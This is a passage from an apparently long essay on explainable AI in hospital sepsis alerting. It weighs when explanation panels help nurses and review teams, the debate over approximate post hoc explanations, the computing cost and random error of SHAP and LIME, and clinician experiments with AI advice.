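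Time pressure raises the standard of accuracy that explanations must meet here, even if the nurse needs only a rough idea of the reasons. The benefit of faithful explanations always has to make up for the harm done by unfaithful ones, and in a hurried decision it has to make up for the delay as well.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The 66% figure is no more reliable than the numbers used to calculate it. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which describes a different kind of decision.

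| Assumption | Share needed, $T=0$ | Share needed, $T=0.2$ | Highest $T$ at which a panel can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 66% | 87% | 0.33 |
| 30% of advice is wrong | 37% | 45% | 1.59 |
| 5% of advice is wrong | 97% | Unattainable | 0.015 |
| Following wrong advice costs 40 | 48% | 59% | 0.93 |
| Rejecting right advice costs 20 | 95% | Unattainable | 0.06 |
| Faithful explanations raise rejection of wrong advice by only 15 points | 96% | Unattainable | 0.03 |
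| Staff ignore unfaithful explanations | 0% | 61% | 0.33 |
| Alerts only: 60% are false, $W=5$, $R=20$ | 51% | 66% | 0.66 |

The last row is closest to Patient A's alert. When the only advice is an alarm, following a false one leads to an unnecessary call and some tests, while rejecting a true one may leave sepsis untreated. Because the second error is more serious, a panel would do harm if false alarms were rare. It helps here because most of the alarms are false, so the nurse has many to catch.

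In this model, higher stakes alone don't require more faithful explanations. Doubling both $W$ and $R$ leaves the 66% requirement unchanged. If the harm from reading stays at 0.2, the same doubling lowers the requirement from 87% to 77%. The requirement depends more on which of the two mistakes is worse and how often the advice is wrong.

The effects on staff are the least certain inputs. If the benefit of a faithful explanation is halved, there is almost no case for a panel, and only a trial with the people who will use it can show how large that benefit is. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends an easier first step: watch how people decide without explanations, then choose the explanations that add most to what they already use. For example, a nurse who has just counted a patient's breaths learns little from a panel that lists fast breathing.

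The model also treats each explanation as either faithful or unfaithful, although explanation error is a matter of degree and depends on the measure. And it assumes that explanations are equally faithful whether the advice is right or wrong. To drop that assumption, let $p_w$ be the faithful share when the advice is wrong and $p_r$ the faithful share when it is right. With the starting values, the condition becomes

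$$0.80\,p_w+0.18\,p_r>0.65+T$$

Although only a tenth of the advice is wrong, fidelity on that tenth counts more than four times as much as fidelity on the rest. Suppose 95% of explanations are faithful when the advice is right, but only 50% are when it is wrong. Overall, 90.5% are faithful, well above the 66% that seemed to be enough. Yet the left side comes to 0.57, so the panel does more harm than good even if reading it takes no time. A hospital that knows only its panel's average fidelity can't rule out a net harm.

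### What it costs a review to name the wrong cause

If a review names the wrong cause, the fault stays in place. Suppose the fault behind Patient B's missed alert leads to 20 events a year across the hospital group that uses the software, and correcting it would prevent all of them. If the review team has a 20% chance of naming the wrong cause, an average of 4 events a year will still happen. Further testing that cuts the chance to 5% would prevent another 3 events a year on average, leaving 1.

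The hospital has to weigh that against the cost of the tests and the delay. On average, the quicker review prevents 16 events a year and the slower one 19, but the slower review prevents none while the extra tests run. It still prevents more events over the first year if the tests add less than about eight weeks. That limit falls to about two weeks if the hospital monitors its results closely enough to notice within three months that a correction has failed. The limit is longer if the ward can protect patients while the tests run, for example by having staff reassess by hand anyone who has no lactate test.

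The 20% and 5% are error rates for the team's conclusion, and the first explanation the team looks at can be wrong much more often. If stored panels point to the wrong cause in 40% of cases, tests that expose half of those errors reduce the error rate to 20%, and tests that expose seven in eight reduce it to 5%. A review can therefore start from a rough explanation if the team then tests it. Explanations are seldom tested this way at the bedside, so an error in the panel carries over into the decision unless the nurse has other evidence.

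Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, offer a more general way to decide how detailed an explanation should be. They consider the audience and the time it has, the harm the system could do, the legal requirements, and whether users or certifiers need explanations. They then choose a level of detail whose benefits exceed its costs. They expect large benefits when an explanation helps to find the cause of a self-driving car's crash. Their seven kinds of cost include lost accuracy, slower product launches and the storage of decision logs. A post-incident review needs those logs, but privacy rules may require the hospital to delete them. The list omits the two costs that matter most for bedside decisions, which are the reader's time and the harm from a false explanation.

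### Reversible decisions and independent checks

If the nurse dismisses a true alert, the software recalculates the score 15 minutes later and may raise the alert again. This second chance to catch the mistake lowers $R$, and at $R=5$ the share of faithful explanations needed falls from 66% to 48%. But if following wrong advice is also easy to undo, $W$ falls too, and the panel can prevent less harm. With $W=10$ and $R$ back at 10, the share needed rises to 95%. Being able to reverse a decision easily is therefore a better reason to leave the explanation out than to accept a false one.

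Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, accepts a lack of explanation when little is at stake, as with an opaque algorithm at a Danish hospital that scores knee osteoarthritis to help sort patients referred by their general practitioners for an MRI scan. For a high-stakes case, Gerdes discusses a hypothetical system that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Gerdes argues that the doctor can't responsibly settle on a treatment with the patient without some account of how the system reached its recommendation.

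The decision model is a poor guide to that second case because it compares only two options, a panel and no panel. Since $W$ is enormous and an hour's reading does no harm, even a rather unfaithful set of explanations would pass. But a surgeon with days to spare can also order another test, ask a colleague, or have an engineer check the explanation before operating.

Clinicians can also rely much less on an AI's explanation when they can check the patient directly. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a sepsis system that offers hypotheses and suggests tests to reduce the uncertainty, instead of stating whether the patient has sepsis. Clinicians then decide based on test results they understand, and they can explain the decision without mentioning the AI. Buijsman also describes a Swedish breast-screening study in which one radiologist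 and one AI system examined the images separately, and a patient went for further testing if either flagged possible cancer. This raised sensitivity and saved work, and the AI did not influence the radiologist's own reading.

These arrangements make explanation error less dangerous at the bedside because fewer decisions depend on the explanation. They work only if the check is independent. Patient A's alert partly reflected a colleague's suspicion, so a nurse who took it as confirmation would count the same suspicion twice.

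### When the AI is more accurate than the clinician

Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its diagnostic system was more accurate than generalist physicians on simulated cases. As advice improves, there are fewer errors for a panel to expose and more correct advice that it could lead clinicians to reject. The next table uses the model's starting values and assumes that every explanation is faithful and takes no time to read.

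| Share of advice that is wrong | Extra wrong advice rejected, per 100 | Extra right advice rejected, per 100 | Net value of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 2.1 | +1.59 |
| 10% | 3 | 2.7 | +0.33 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 2.85 | +0.015 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 2.94 | −0.17 |

If fewer than about 4.8% of the recommendations are wrong, this panel isn't worth showing even with perfect fidelity. This calculation assumes that staff react the same way whatever the error rate, but people who know that a system is nearly always right may overrule it less often. A low average error rate can also hide a group of patients for whom the advice is poor. If the ward's software were wrong about 2% of all patients but 30% of those with no lactate test, a panel could help with patients who lack the test and do harm with the rest. The hospital might then show the panel for that group only.

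Buijsman argues, against some philosophers who think only accuracy matters, that patients are affected by the final decision, which an accurate system may fail to improve. In one experiment he reviews, participants judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They scored 55.5% without it and 53.9% with it, mainly because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, professional recruiters did worse with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort. Buijsman thinks good explanations could give the first group a reason to defer to the AI and the recruiters a reason to stay alert, but he concedes that the usual kinds have so far brought little or no improvement.

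*Stop comparing spells* illustrates the choice between accuracy and transparency with two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five familiar variables and detects 75% of arrests. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can fully interpret and detects 85%. The paper first argues that such gaps often reflect too little work on the transparent model. Even a real gap can be lost fairly easily if explanations mislead staff. If staff acted on every correct warning from the simple model, but misleading explanations caused them to dismiss 12% of the opaque model's correct warnings, they would act in time for about 75 of every 100 arrests with either model.

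A system's high accuracy doesn't lower the standard for explanations used in a review. A review begins after something has gone wrong, so the system's accuracy on other patients doesn't show that its advice was right for the patient under review. Reviewers still have to find the correct cause of each incident, although a more accurate system leads to fewer reviews.

### The dispute over approximate explanations

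*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs explanations and finds neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Much of the disagreement concerns post hoc explanations, which only approximate the model. The argument against them has several premises, and a reader can accept some without accepting all.

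A short explanation of a model must leave things out, but each statement in it can still be true. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one with perfect fidelity would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), by Babic, Gerke and colleagues, makes the same point. The argument holds for a substitute model that is supposed to reproduce the original's answer for every patient, but an explanation of a single output can claim much less. For example, "With a normal lactate result, Patient A would score 61" can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model.

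Rudin's stronger argument is that a stand-in can give nearly the same answers as the model while using different inputs. Most models that predict reoffending explicitly use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a stand-in could predict fairly well from race and then show race as the reason. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and inferred that COMPAS did too, but Rudin thinks COMPAS may use race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The ward's panel has a similar fault, because its total is right but its account of lactate is wrong.

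Whether 90% agreement with the model is enough depends on which cases the explanation errors fall in. Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, one can't trust the explanations or the model behind them. This is too strict as a general rule, because clinicians act every day on tests that are wrong more often than that, and in the decision model a faithful share of 66% can be enough. But Rudin's worry is justified when the errors are concentrated in the cases that matter, such as those where the advice is wrong. The panel that was faithful 90.5% of the time did net harm because half of its explanations failed in those cases.

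Babic and colleagues add that post hoc reasons give only "ersatz understanding", because readers believe they understand the model better when the reasons may have nothing to do with how it reached its prediction. Several philosophers reply that science is full of useful falsehoods. For example, physicists predict gas pressure well while treating molecules as points with no size, a deliberate distortion called an idealisation. *Idealization and Explainable AI* proposes that explanation models can work in the same way and, when things go well, help people understand why a system made a particular recommendation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise points out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth.

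This reply holds only under certain conditions, which existing methods may not meet. Sullivan gives a way to tell successful idealisations from deceptive distortions, and finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods can fail as idealisations, though there may be remedies. Patient A's panel shows how this can happen. It replaces "somebody ordered the test" with "the result was high", but nobody chose that substitution, and the nurse has no warning of when it will mislead. Physicists, by contrast, know that molecules have size and know roughly when ignoring it will spoil a prediction.

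*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues for a more modest kind of understanding, the ability to predict how a system's output will change when its inputs change. It cites a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved that ability. Buijsman cites the same experiment among studies in which explanations did little or nothing to improve people's reliance on an AI or their overall performance. Both accounts can be right because a person may learn to predict a model's output without learning when to overrule it.

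The critics' fourth premise is that post hoc explanations don't help with individual patients and may do harm. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) consider current methods unlikely to increase trust or transparency, or reduce bias, in decisions about individual patients. Hatherley and colleagues reply by citing an experiment in which radiologists found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI's output came with heatmaps. This result refutes the claim that such explanations never help, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps were faithful, since even random highlighting improves decisions in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment.

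Hatherley and colleagues also ask why software should be held to a higher standard than human experts, whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached a judgement either. The comparison is partly fair, but the nurse can question a colleague, and colleagues make different mistakes, whereas a faulty panel may repeat the same mistake on every ward that uses it.

The critics have a stronger case on the final premise, which concerns investigations. Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations can obscure the source of a mistake, especially when a system has several opaque components that each need their own partial explanation. Rudin adds that an investigator then has two models to troubleshoot. Hatherley and colleagues claim three main benefits for explanations (better functional understanding, more accurate decisions and help in justifying those decisions), but these do not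 include finding out why a system failed.

An example in their notes shows why justification isn't enough for that. A manager turns down an improvement to an organisation's technical infrastructure, citing a lack of money. Money really is short, so the justification is good, but the manager is actually worried about how the change would affect their own role, so finding the money wouldn't change the decision. Similarly, the normal temperature and blood pressure in Patient B's panel would justify a low score, but they may not be why the model gave one.

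Babic and colleagues make one exception, for researchers who use many different approximations of a model to generate hypotheses that they can then test. This exception suits a review and matches the calculation above, in which a team could start with panels that were wrong 40% of the time as long as its tests exposed most of the errors.

The critics disagree about what should replace post hoc explanations. Rudin wants interpretable models and says they need not be less accurate, at least on structured data with meaningful variables. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms it compared differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the results also helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough internal and external validation of the model. Babic and colleagues recommend clinical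 trials for at least some higher-risk devices and suggest letting users see how the output changes when they vary the inputs. They would insist on an interpretable model for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, because fairness requires that the rules be clear in advance.

Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models is worth trying seriously for sepsis alerts. The data are mostly vital signs and laboratory results, and Babic and colleagues agree that complex models may have little advantage when a prediction uses relatively few items from the medical record. A hospital that found an equally accurate interpretable model would no longer need approximate explanations. Where no such model exists, Gerdes's compromise is more practical: test the system on past records and in a real clinical setting, then add post hoc explanations that are useful without being exhaustive. However,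 this testing measures how often the system's advice is right, not the fidelity of its explanations.

### Less detail, but no false reasons

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, start from the view that explainability depends on context, audience and purpose, and isn't a single well-defined property that developers can measure and maximise. On that view, an approximation can be good enough for the nurse and inadequate for the review team. The view leaves open how the two explanations may differ. If usefulness is the only standard, a hospital could justify a reassuring but false explanation at the bedside. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes two failures: faithful explanations that nobody can use, and readable ones only weakly linked to what the model did.

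*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) allows an explanation to leave out computational steps or secondary factors, because this reduces its completeness but not its fidelity. The explanation may also describe the model more coarsely, provided that it keeps the structure relevant to the decision and is marked as approximate. It must never give reasons or causal relations that the model doesn't support. The paper's test is "not how much is said but whether what is said holds". When more is at stake, less simplification is allowed and the checks are stricter.

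These rules are based on earlier theory and on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The nursing staff showed no interest in how algorithms work and, when busy, wanted only the conclusion. One of the experts warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in critical areas of medicine. Twelve people are too few to show what clinicians in general need, and home care differs greatly from a surgical ward at night. But the distinction between omitting information and giving false information doesn't depend on the interviews. It also fits the decision model, in which unfaithful explanations do harm whether the advice is right or wrong.

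The rule is hard to apply. Whether "high lactate" is a correct reason for Patient A depends on how the engineer removes the lactate result. A correct reason can also mislead by leaving out another reason, as "lactate" did in the alert with two sufficient reasons.

Meske and colleagues want explanations to omit less detail as decisions become more critical, but the most critical decisions on a ward often leave the least time for reading. They let clinical experts and the hospital choose which factors must always appear. Sometimes the more accurate panel takes no longer to read. For Patient A, the panel could replace "high lactate, 21 points" with "lactate test ordered, 18 points".

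## How computing time limits fidelity

Some explanation methods run the model hundreds or thousands of times to explain one score. If the software cuts this calculation short so that the nurse can see the explanation with the alert, the numbers in the explanation contain more random error. A review team can let the same calculation run overnight.

### Sampling and its random error

An exact Shapley value depends on the model's score for every possible group of inputs. Twenty inputs form about a million groups, which take 17 minutes to score at one millisecond each. Thirty inputs would take 12 days. KernelSHAP uses a random sample of the groups instead:

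1. Choose a random group of inputs to keep, and replace the rest with values from a reference patient. One altered copy of Patient A's record might keep the real lactate and breathing rate but take its heart rate and temperature from somebody else.
2. Run the model on the copy and record the score. Each run is one query.
3. Repeat with new random groups until the time or the allowance of queries runs out.
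4. Find the additive formula (a starting value plus one number for each input kept) that best fits the recorded scores. Those numbers are the attributions.

LIME works in much the same way. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, treat both methods as a weighted regression, which in outline is

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(z_k)\,\big[s(z_k)-\phi_0-\phi^{\top}z_k\big]^2$$

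Here $z_k$ records which inputs copy $k$ keeps, $s(z_k)$ is the model's score for that copy, $\phi_0$ is the starting value and $\phi$ is the list of attributions. The two methods differ in the weight $\pi$. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the patient, while KernelSHAP gives more to copies that keep very few inputs or nearly all of them, because that weighting makes the attributions equal the Shapley values.

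An input's apparent contribution varies from copy to copy, depending on which other inputs the method replaced at the same time. Averaging over many copies cancels much of this variation. If single queries have a spread (standard deviation) of $\sigma$, the standard error after $n$ independent queries is

$$\text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so halving the error takes four times as many queries. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, prove this rate for a modified version of the method, and their experiments suggest that it holds for the ordinary version too.

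Suppose, for illustration, that the spread is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and that two inputs truly contribute 0.050 and 0.040. After 400 queries, each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, which is one point on the ward's panel. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}\times 0.01\approx 0.014$, which is larger than the true difference of 0.010. The panel then lists the two inputs in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

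| Queries | Standard error | Time at 1 ms each, in sequence | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.1 s | 36% |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.4 s | 24% |
| 2,500 | 0.004 | 2.5 s | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 10 s | 0.02% |

KernelSHAP's errors aren't quite independent, because the attributions have to add up to a fixed total. If one is too high, others are too low. With 20 equally uncertain inputs, this dependence raises the 24% only to about 25%.

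This matters more when the contributions are close in size. Patient A's heart rate adds 12 points and breathing rate adds 9, and an explanation based on 400 queries would reverse their order less than 2% of the time. Even then, the nurse would probably act the same way. The correct order matters more to a review team sorting through a dozen small contributions to Patient B's low score, and the team has more time to run extra queries.

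Estimates from very small samples can be less accurate than the square-root rule suggests. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) tested KernelSHAP on models of physical systems with 256 inputs. With 512 queries, the regression was close to unsolvable, and on three of four problems the results were too poor to fit on the graph. Two runs for the same patient can also produce different panels. Developers can prevent that by reusing the same random numbers, but then the software repeats the same error each time, and staff lose a sign that the panel is unreliable.

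### Errors that more queries leave in place

The main fault in Patient A's panel is that it attributes 21 points to high lactate when 18 of them came from the test having been ordered. Random error is small by comparison, with a standard error of about 1 point after 400 queries and 0.2 after 10,000. Running the extra queries would make the 21-point estimate more precise but would not correct the attribution.

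An additive formula can also be the wrong form for the model, as it was for the alert with two sufficient reasons, and more queries cannot correct that. Slack and colleagues distinguish this mismatch between formula and model from the uncertainty about each attribution. As queries accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks to zero, but the mismatch settles at a fixed level.

The reference patient is another source of lasting error. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, warn that the "average" patient in a dataset may not resemble any typical clinical case. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight ways of filling in the replaced inputs, on data that included maternal health records. Two ways of drawing values from real records gave similar rankings, but setting every replaced input to zero gave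 rankings that didn't match them. (Taken literally, a reference patient with every input at zero has no heartbeat.)

Attributions can also change with the data. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* notes that SHAP values for complex records or rare outcomes can vary substantially when researchers resample the patients, and recommends reporting that variation as an interval. An interval that covers only the random choice of queries would omit the variation from resampling patients.

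### How long explanations take

Recent timings of AI explanations differ widely. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining their mortality predictions for 137,778 hospital patients would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 with LIME, or about 7.8 and 1.7 seconds per patient. Fah, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults*, timed explanations for models that classify people at different points on the path to Alzheimer's disease. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) used ten general datasets and two high-end graphics processors.

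| Source | KernelSHAP, per case | LIME, per case | Fastest alternative, per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 7.8 s | 1.7 s | Chefer's attention-based method, under 0.1 s |
| Fah and colleagues | 32 s | 0.16 s | TreeSHAP, for tree models only, under 0.01 s |
| *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction* | 54 s | 15 s | The interpretable model itself, about 0.03 s |

Much of the difference in running time comes from the model being explained. In Fah and colleagues' study, LIME took 0.16 seconds to run 5,000 altered copies of the input, or about 0.03 milliseconds per copy. In Fan and colleagues' study, it took 1.7 seconds to run 200 copies, or about 8 milliseconds per copy. A hospital therefore has to time the method on its own model and equipment.

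Fan and colleagues call KernelSHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for this kind of model. That is too strong for a single alert, since the nurse could get a panel eight seconds after the alarm, but it is fair for a whole hospital population. Suppose the software covers 1,000 patients and stores a panel with every score, as it did for Patient B. At 0.4 seconds per panel, one machine finishes a round in seven minutes. At 10 seconds per panel, it needs nearly three hours, but the next scores are due in 15 minutes. The hospital must then buy about a dozen machines, explain fewer scores or accept more random error.

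Developers sometimes report explanation time only as a multiple of prediction time. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection software, points out that this ratio can be huge even when the explanation is quick enough, because the prediction may take only tens of microseconds. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes end-to-end latency in its pre-deployment tests of clinical AI, along with a check on whether SHAP's top three inputs stay consistent. It measures mean latency, so a ward should also look at the slowest cases, because a panel that usually takes one second but occasionally takes thirty will sometimes appear after the nurse has decided.

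### Ways to meet a time limit

A hospital that can use a model built from decision trees avoids sampling, because TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values without scoring every group of inputs. This restricts the hospital's choice of model but may sacrifice little accuracy on tabular data. When Fah and colleagues separated people with mild cognitive impairment from unimpaired people, gradient-boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.88 and a neural network reached 0.70. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it.) Correlated inputs can still distort the attributions, as they do with KernelSHAP.

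For neural networks, methods that use the model's internal calculations are often faster than sampling. In Fan and colleagues' tests, Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and Chefer's method was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. Both were also more faithful than KernelSHAP, the slowest method, in most comparisons. But they need access to the inside of the model, which a hospital may not have if it buys the software from a vendor.

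Developers can also train a second network on many patients in advance to predict the attributions, so that it can explain a new patient in a single pass. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared such networks with a long KernelSHAP run. The two methods agreed on the most important input 80% to 90% of the time for six of the eight definitions, and 63% and 53% of the time for the other two. The researchers consider this high fidelity overall. For a panel with room for two or three reasons, a different top reason in one case out of ten is a lot, unless most of the disagreements involve nearly tied inputs.

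Training the main model to produce its own attributions can work better. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cut the average time from KernelSHAP's 610 seconds to 0.06, and the results accounted for 96% of the variation in KernelSHAP's attributions. The same design without training on attributions accounted for only 18%. The comparison covered datasets with few inputs, because KernelSHAP was too slow for the rest. Even with good average agreement, a trained explainer may do poorly on unusual patients, whose panels a review is likely to need.

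Precomputing panels moves the work to a time when nobody is waiting. The ward's software could prepare panels only for patients who score above 50, so that one is ready if the score crosses 60. If a nurse then enters a new heart rate, the prepared panel describes an old record, and the software has to recompute it or show when it was computed. Patient B, at 43, would have no stored panel. This matters little if the hospital keeps the record and the model version, because the review team can compute a better panel later.

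An inherently interpretable model needs no separate calculation to explain its output. *SHAPoint* (2025), for example, builds point-based risk scores that staff can add up by hand, and its tests included intensive-care records. But an explanation that is quick to compute and exact can still rely on inputs that are hard to understand. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) describes a sepsis model that is explainable by design and gives Shapley values for each patient. For one patient, the largest contribution came from the lowest level of exhaled carbon dioxide recorded while calcium was above 8.075. The paper describes such contributors as very easy to understand, but that seems doubtful for a nurse on a night shift.

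### Explanations that report their own uncertainty

A sampling method can estimate its own random error as it runs. Covert and Lee stop the calculation when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction $t$ of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. They also forecast how many queries that will take:

$$\hat N=\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{t\times\text{gap}}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest spread per query. If Patient A's attributions run from 1 to 21 points, the gap is 0.20. With a spread of 0.2 and $t=1\%$, the forecast is 10,000 queries, or 10 seconds. Covert and Lee also found a way to need fewer: for each random group of inputs, they run the opposite group as well. This made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average over four datasets, with a range from 2.5 to 14. At the average saving, the 10 seconds would fall to about 1.1 with no loss of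 precision.

Slack and colleagues give each attribution a credible interval, a range that should contain the value a very long run would produce. In one of their examples, LIME produced contradictory rankings with 100 and 2,000 queries. The intervals after 100 queries overlapped, showing that the order was still uncertain. They checked the method on two tabular datasets by comparing intervals from 100 queries with estimates from 10,000. The 95% intervals contained the 10,000-query estimate about 96% of the time for LIME and 88% to 90% of the time for KernelSHAP, so the KernelSHAP intervals were somewhat too narrow.

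Their method can also use a small first batch of queries to predict how many more a given precision will require. In a test on images of handwritten digits, that number ranged from 200 to 20,000 depending on the image and the precision. A fixed allowance of 400 queries would therefore give some patients a precise panel and others an imprecise one, and the screen would not show which was which. If the intervals for two inputs overlap, the ward's software could list the inputs as equally important, which would take the nurse no longer to read than a ranking that might be wrong.

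These estimates need detailed output from the model. Brom tested a commercial model that rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and none of the methods tried gave reliable intervals for the effect of a single word. A review team that can see only the ward's whole-number scores might have the same trouble estimating small contributions.

### Explanations with guarantees

Even a reliable 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty. Formal methods instead prove a statement about the model. Some find a set of inputs that guarantees the output. In the alert with two sufficient reasons, for example, high lactate guarantees the alert whatever the breathing rate. Slack and colleagues note that these methods don't work for every type of model and don't measure how much each input contributes.

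*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes proven upper and lower bounds on Shapley values for neural networks. The algorithm sorts the possible groups of inputs into batches, such as those that include lactate and those that don't. For each batch, it calculates the highest and lowest contribution the input being scored could make, and it uses these to bound that input's Shapley value. It then splits the batches further until the bounds are close enough or meet.

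On a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, the algorithm with guaranteed error bounds took 49 seconds to get every attribution within 10% of the model's output and 322 seconds to get within 1%. It couldn't compute exact values within its memory limit and ten-minute time limit. On a dataset with 60 inputs, it got within 10% in 13 seconds but never got within 1%, and on three other datasets it produced no useful bounds. A single KernelSHAP run is much faster but doesn't measure its error. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure that error took longer than the guaranteed algorithm on two of three datasets.

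For Patient A's score of 64, a 10% margin is 6.4 points either way. Heart rate's contribution would be between 5.6 and 18.4 points and breathing rate's between 2.6 and 15.4. Because these ranges overlap, the nurse would have spent most of her minute waiting for a proof that couldn't rank the two. A 1% margin would separate them, and a review team can wait the five minutes it takes. The team would still have to choose the reference patient carefully, because the algorithm could prove that lactate contributed 21 points without showing how much came from the test result and how much from the test having been ordered.

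## How clinicians use explanations under time pressure

Even a faithful panel that appears at once helps Patient A only if the nurse decides better after reading it. The ward's decision model assumed that faithful explanations help staff reject wrong advice and that unfaithful ones hinder them. Experiments give that assumption only limited support. Adding explanations to the advice has often changed decisions very little. Some explanations raised average accuracy but did not reduce overreliance, which means following an AI recommendation that is wrong.

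### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, put physicians under deliberate time stress. They asked 32 anaesthesia and intensive-care physicians in Vienna to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from paper records. Each physician then saw an estimate from one of two supposed AI systems and could revise the rating. Both systems gave the same estimate for a given patient, but only one showed reasons. The researchers measured how far physicians moved towards the advice:

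$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{initial rating}-\text{rating after advice}}{\text{initial rating}-\text{advice}}$$

A physician who first estimates 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 46% gives the advice a weight of 0.3. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.115). Physicians didn't change their estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved halfway to the advice.

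The explanation was a chart of influential factors, some real and some invented, with randomly generated values. Months later, the physicians who still remembered the two systems gave a median trust score of 7 out of 10 to the one with the chart and 4 to the other. The meaningless chart had apparently increased trust in the system without increasing its influence on the physicians' ratings. The study measured only influence, so it can't show whether the advice made the ratings more accurate.

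In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), explanations added little to the effect of an AI's suggestions on doctors' prescriptions. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for 16 patients on a screen. Depending on the case, they had no help, saw what other doctors had prescribed, saw an AI's suggested doses, or saw those doses with a list of the inputs that mattered most. Compared with having no help, seeing the AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, and seeing it with an explanation shifted them by 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation.

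Cases took about 80 seconds in all four conditions, so the explanation added no measurable time, perhaps because doctors barely read it. Some commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice, so a satisfaction questionnaire may tell a hospital little about the effect of its panel. The experiment couldn't separate good influence from bad because nobody knows the correct doses for these patients.

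In a JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with AI advice that included predictions the researchers knew to be biased. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the study. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in nine written cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. An ordinary model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above baseline. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm.

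The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations in that study highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could see that the model was relying on the wrong features, but their accuracy still didn't recover. The study used written cases in a survey, though, and clinicians might have looked more carefully with a real patient.

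A 2024 experiment on reading chest radiographs compared two kinds of AI explanation. In the experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight cases with advice from a simulated AI, which was right in six and wrong in two. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the suspicious parts of the image, and the others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes on the patient's image | Typical example image |
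|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, diagnoses were clearly more accurate with boxes than with example images; the small difference when it was wrong could be chance. Over the experiment's mix of cases, accuracy comes to 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with example images. When the advice was wrong, roughly three out of four diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind beats advice alone. It also couldn't test whether explanations were faithful to a model, because radiologists had made them by hand for a system that didn't exist.

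### Results from 2025 and 2026

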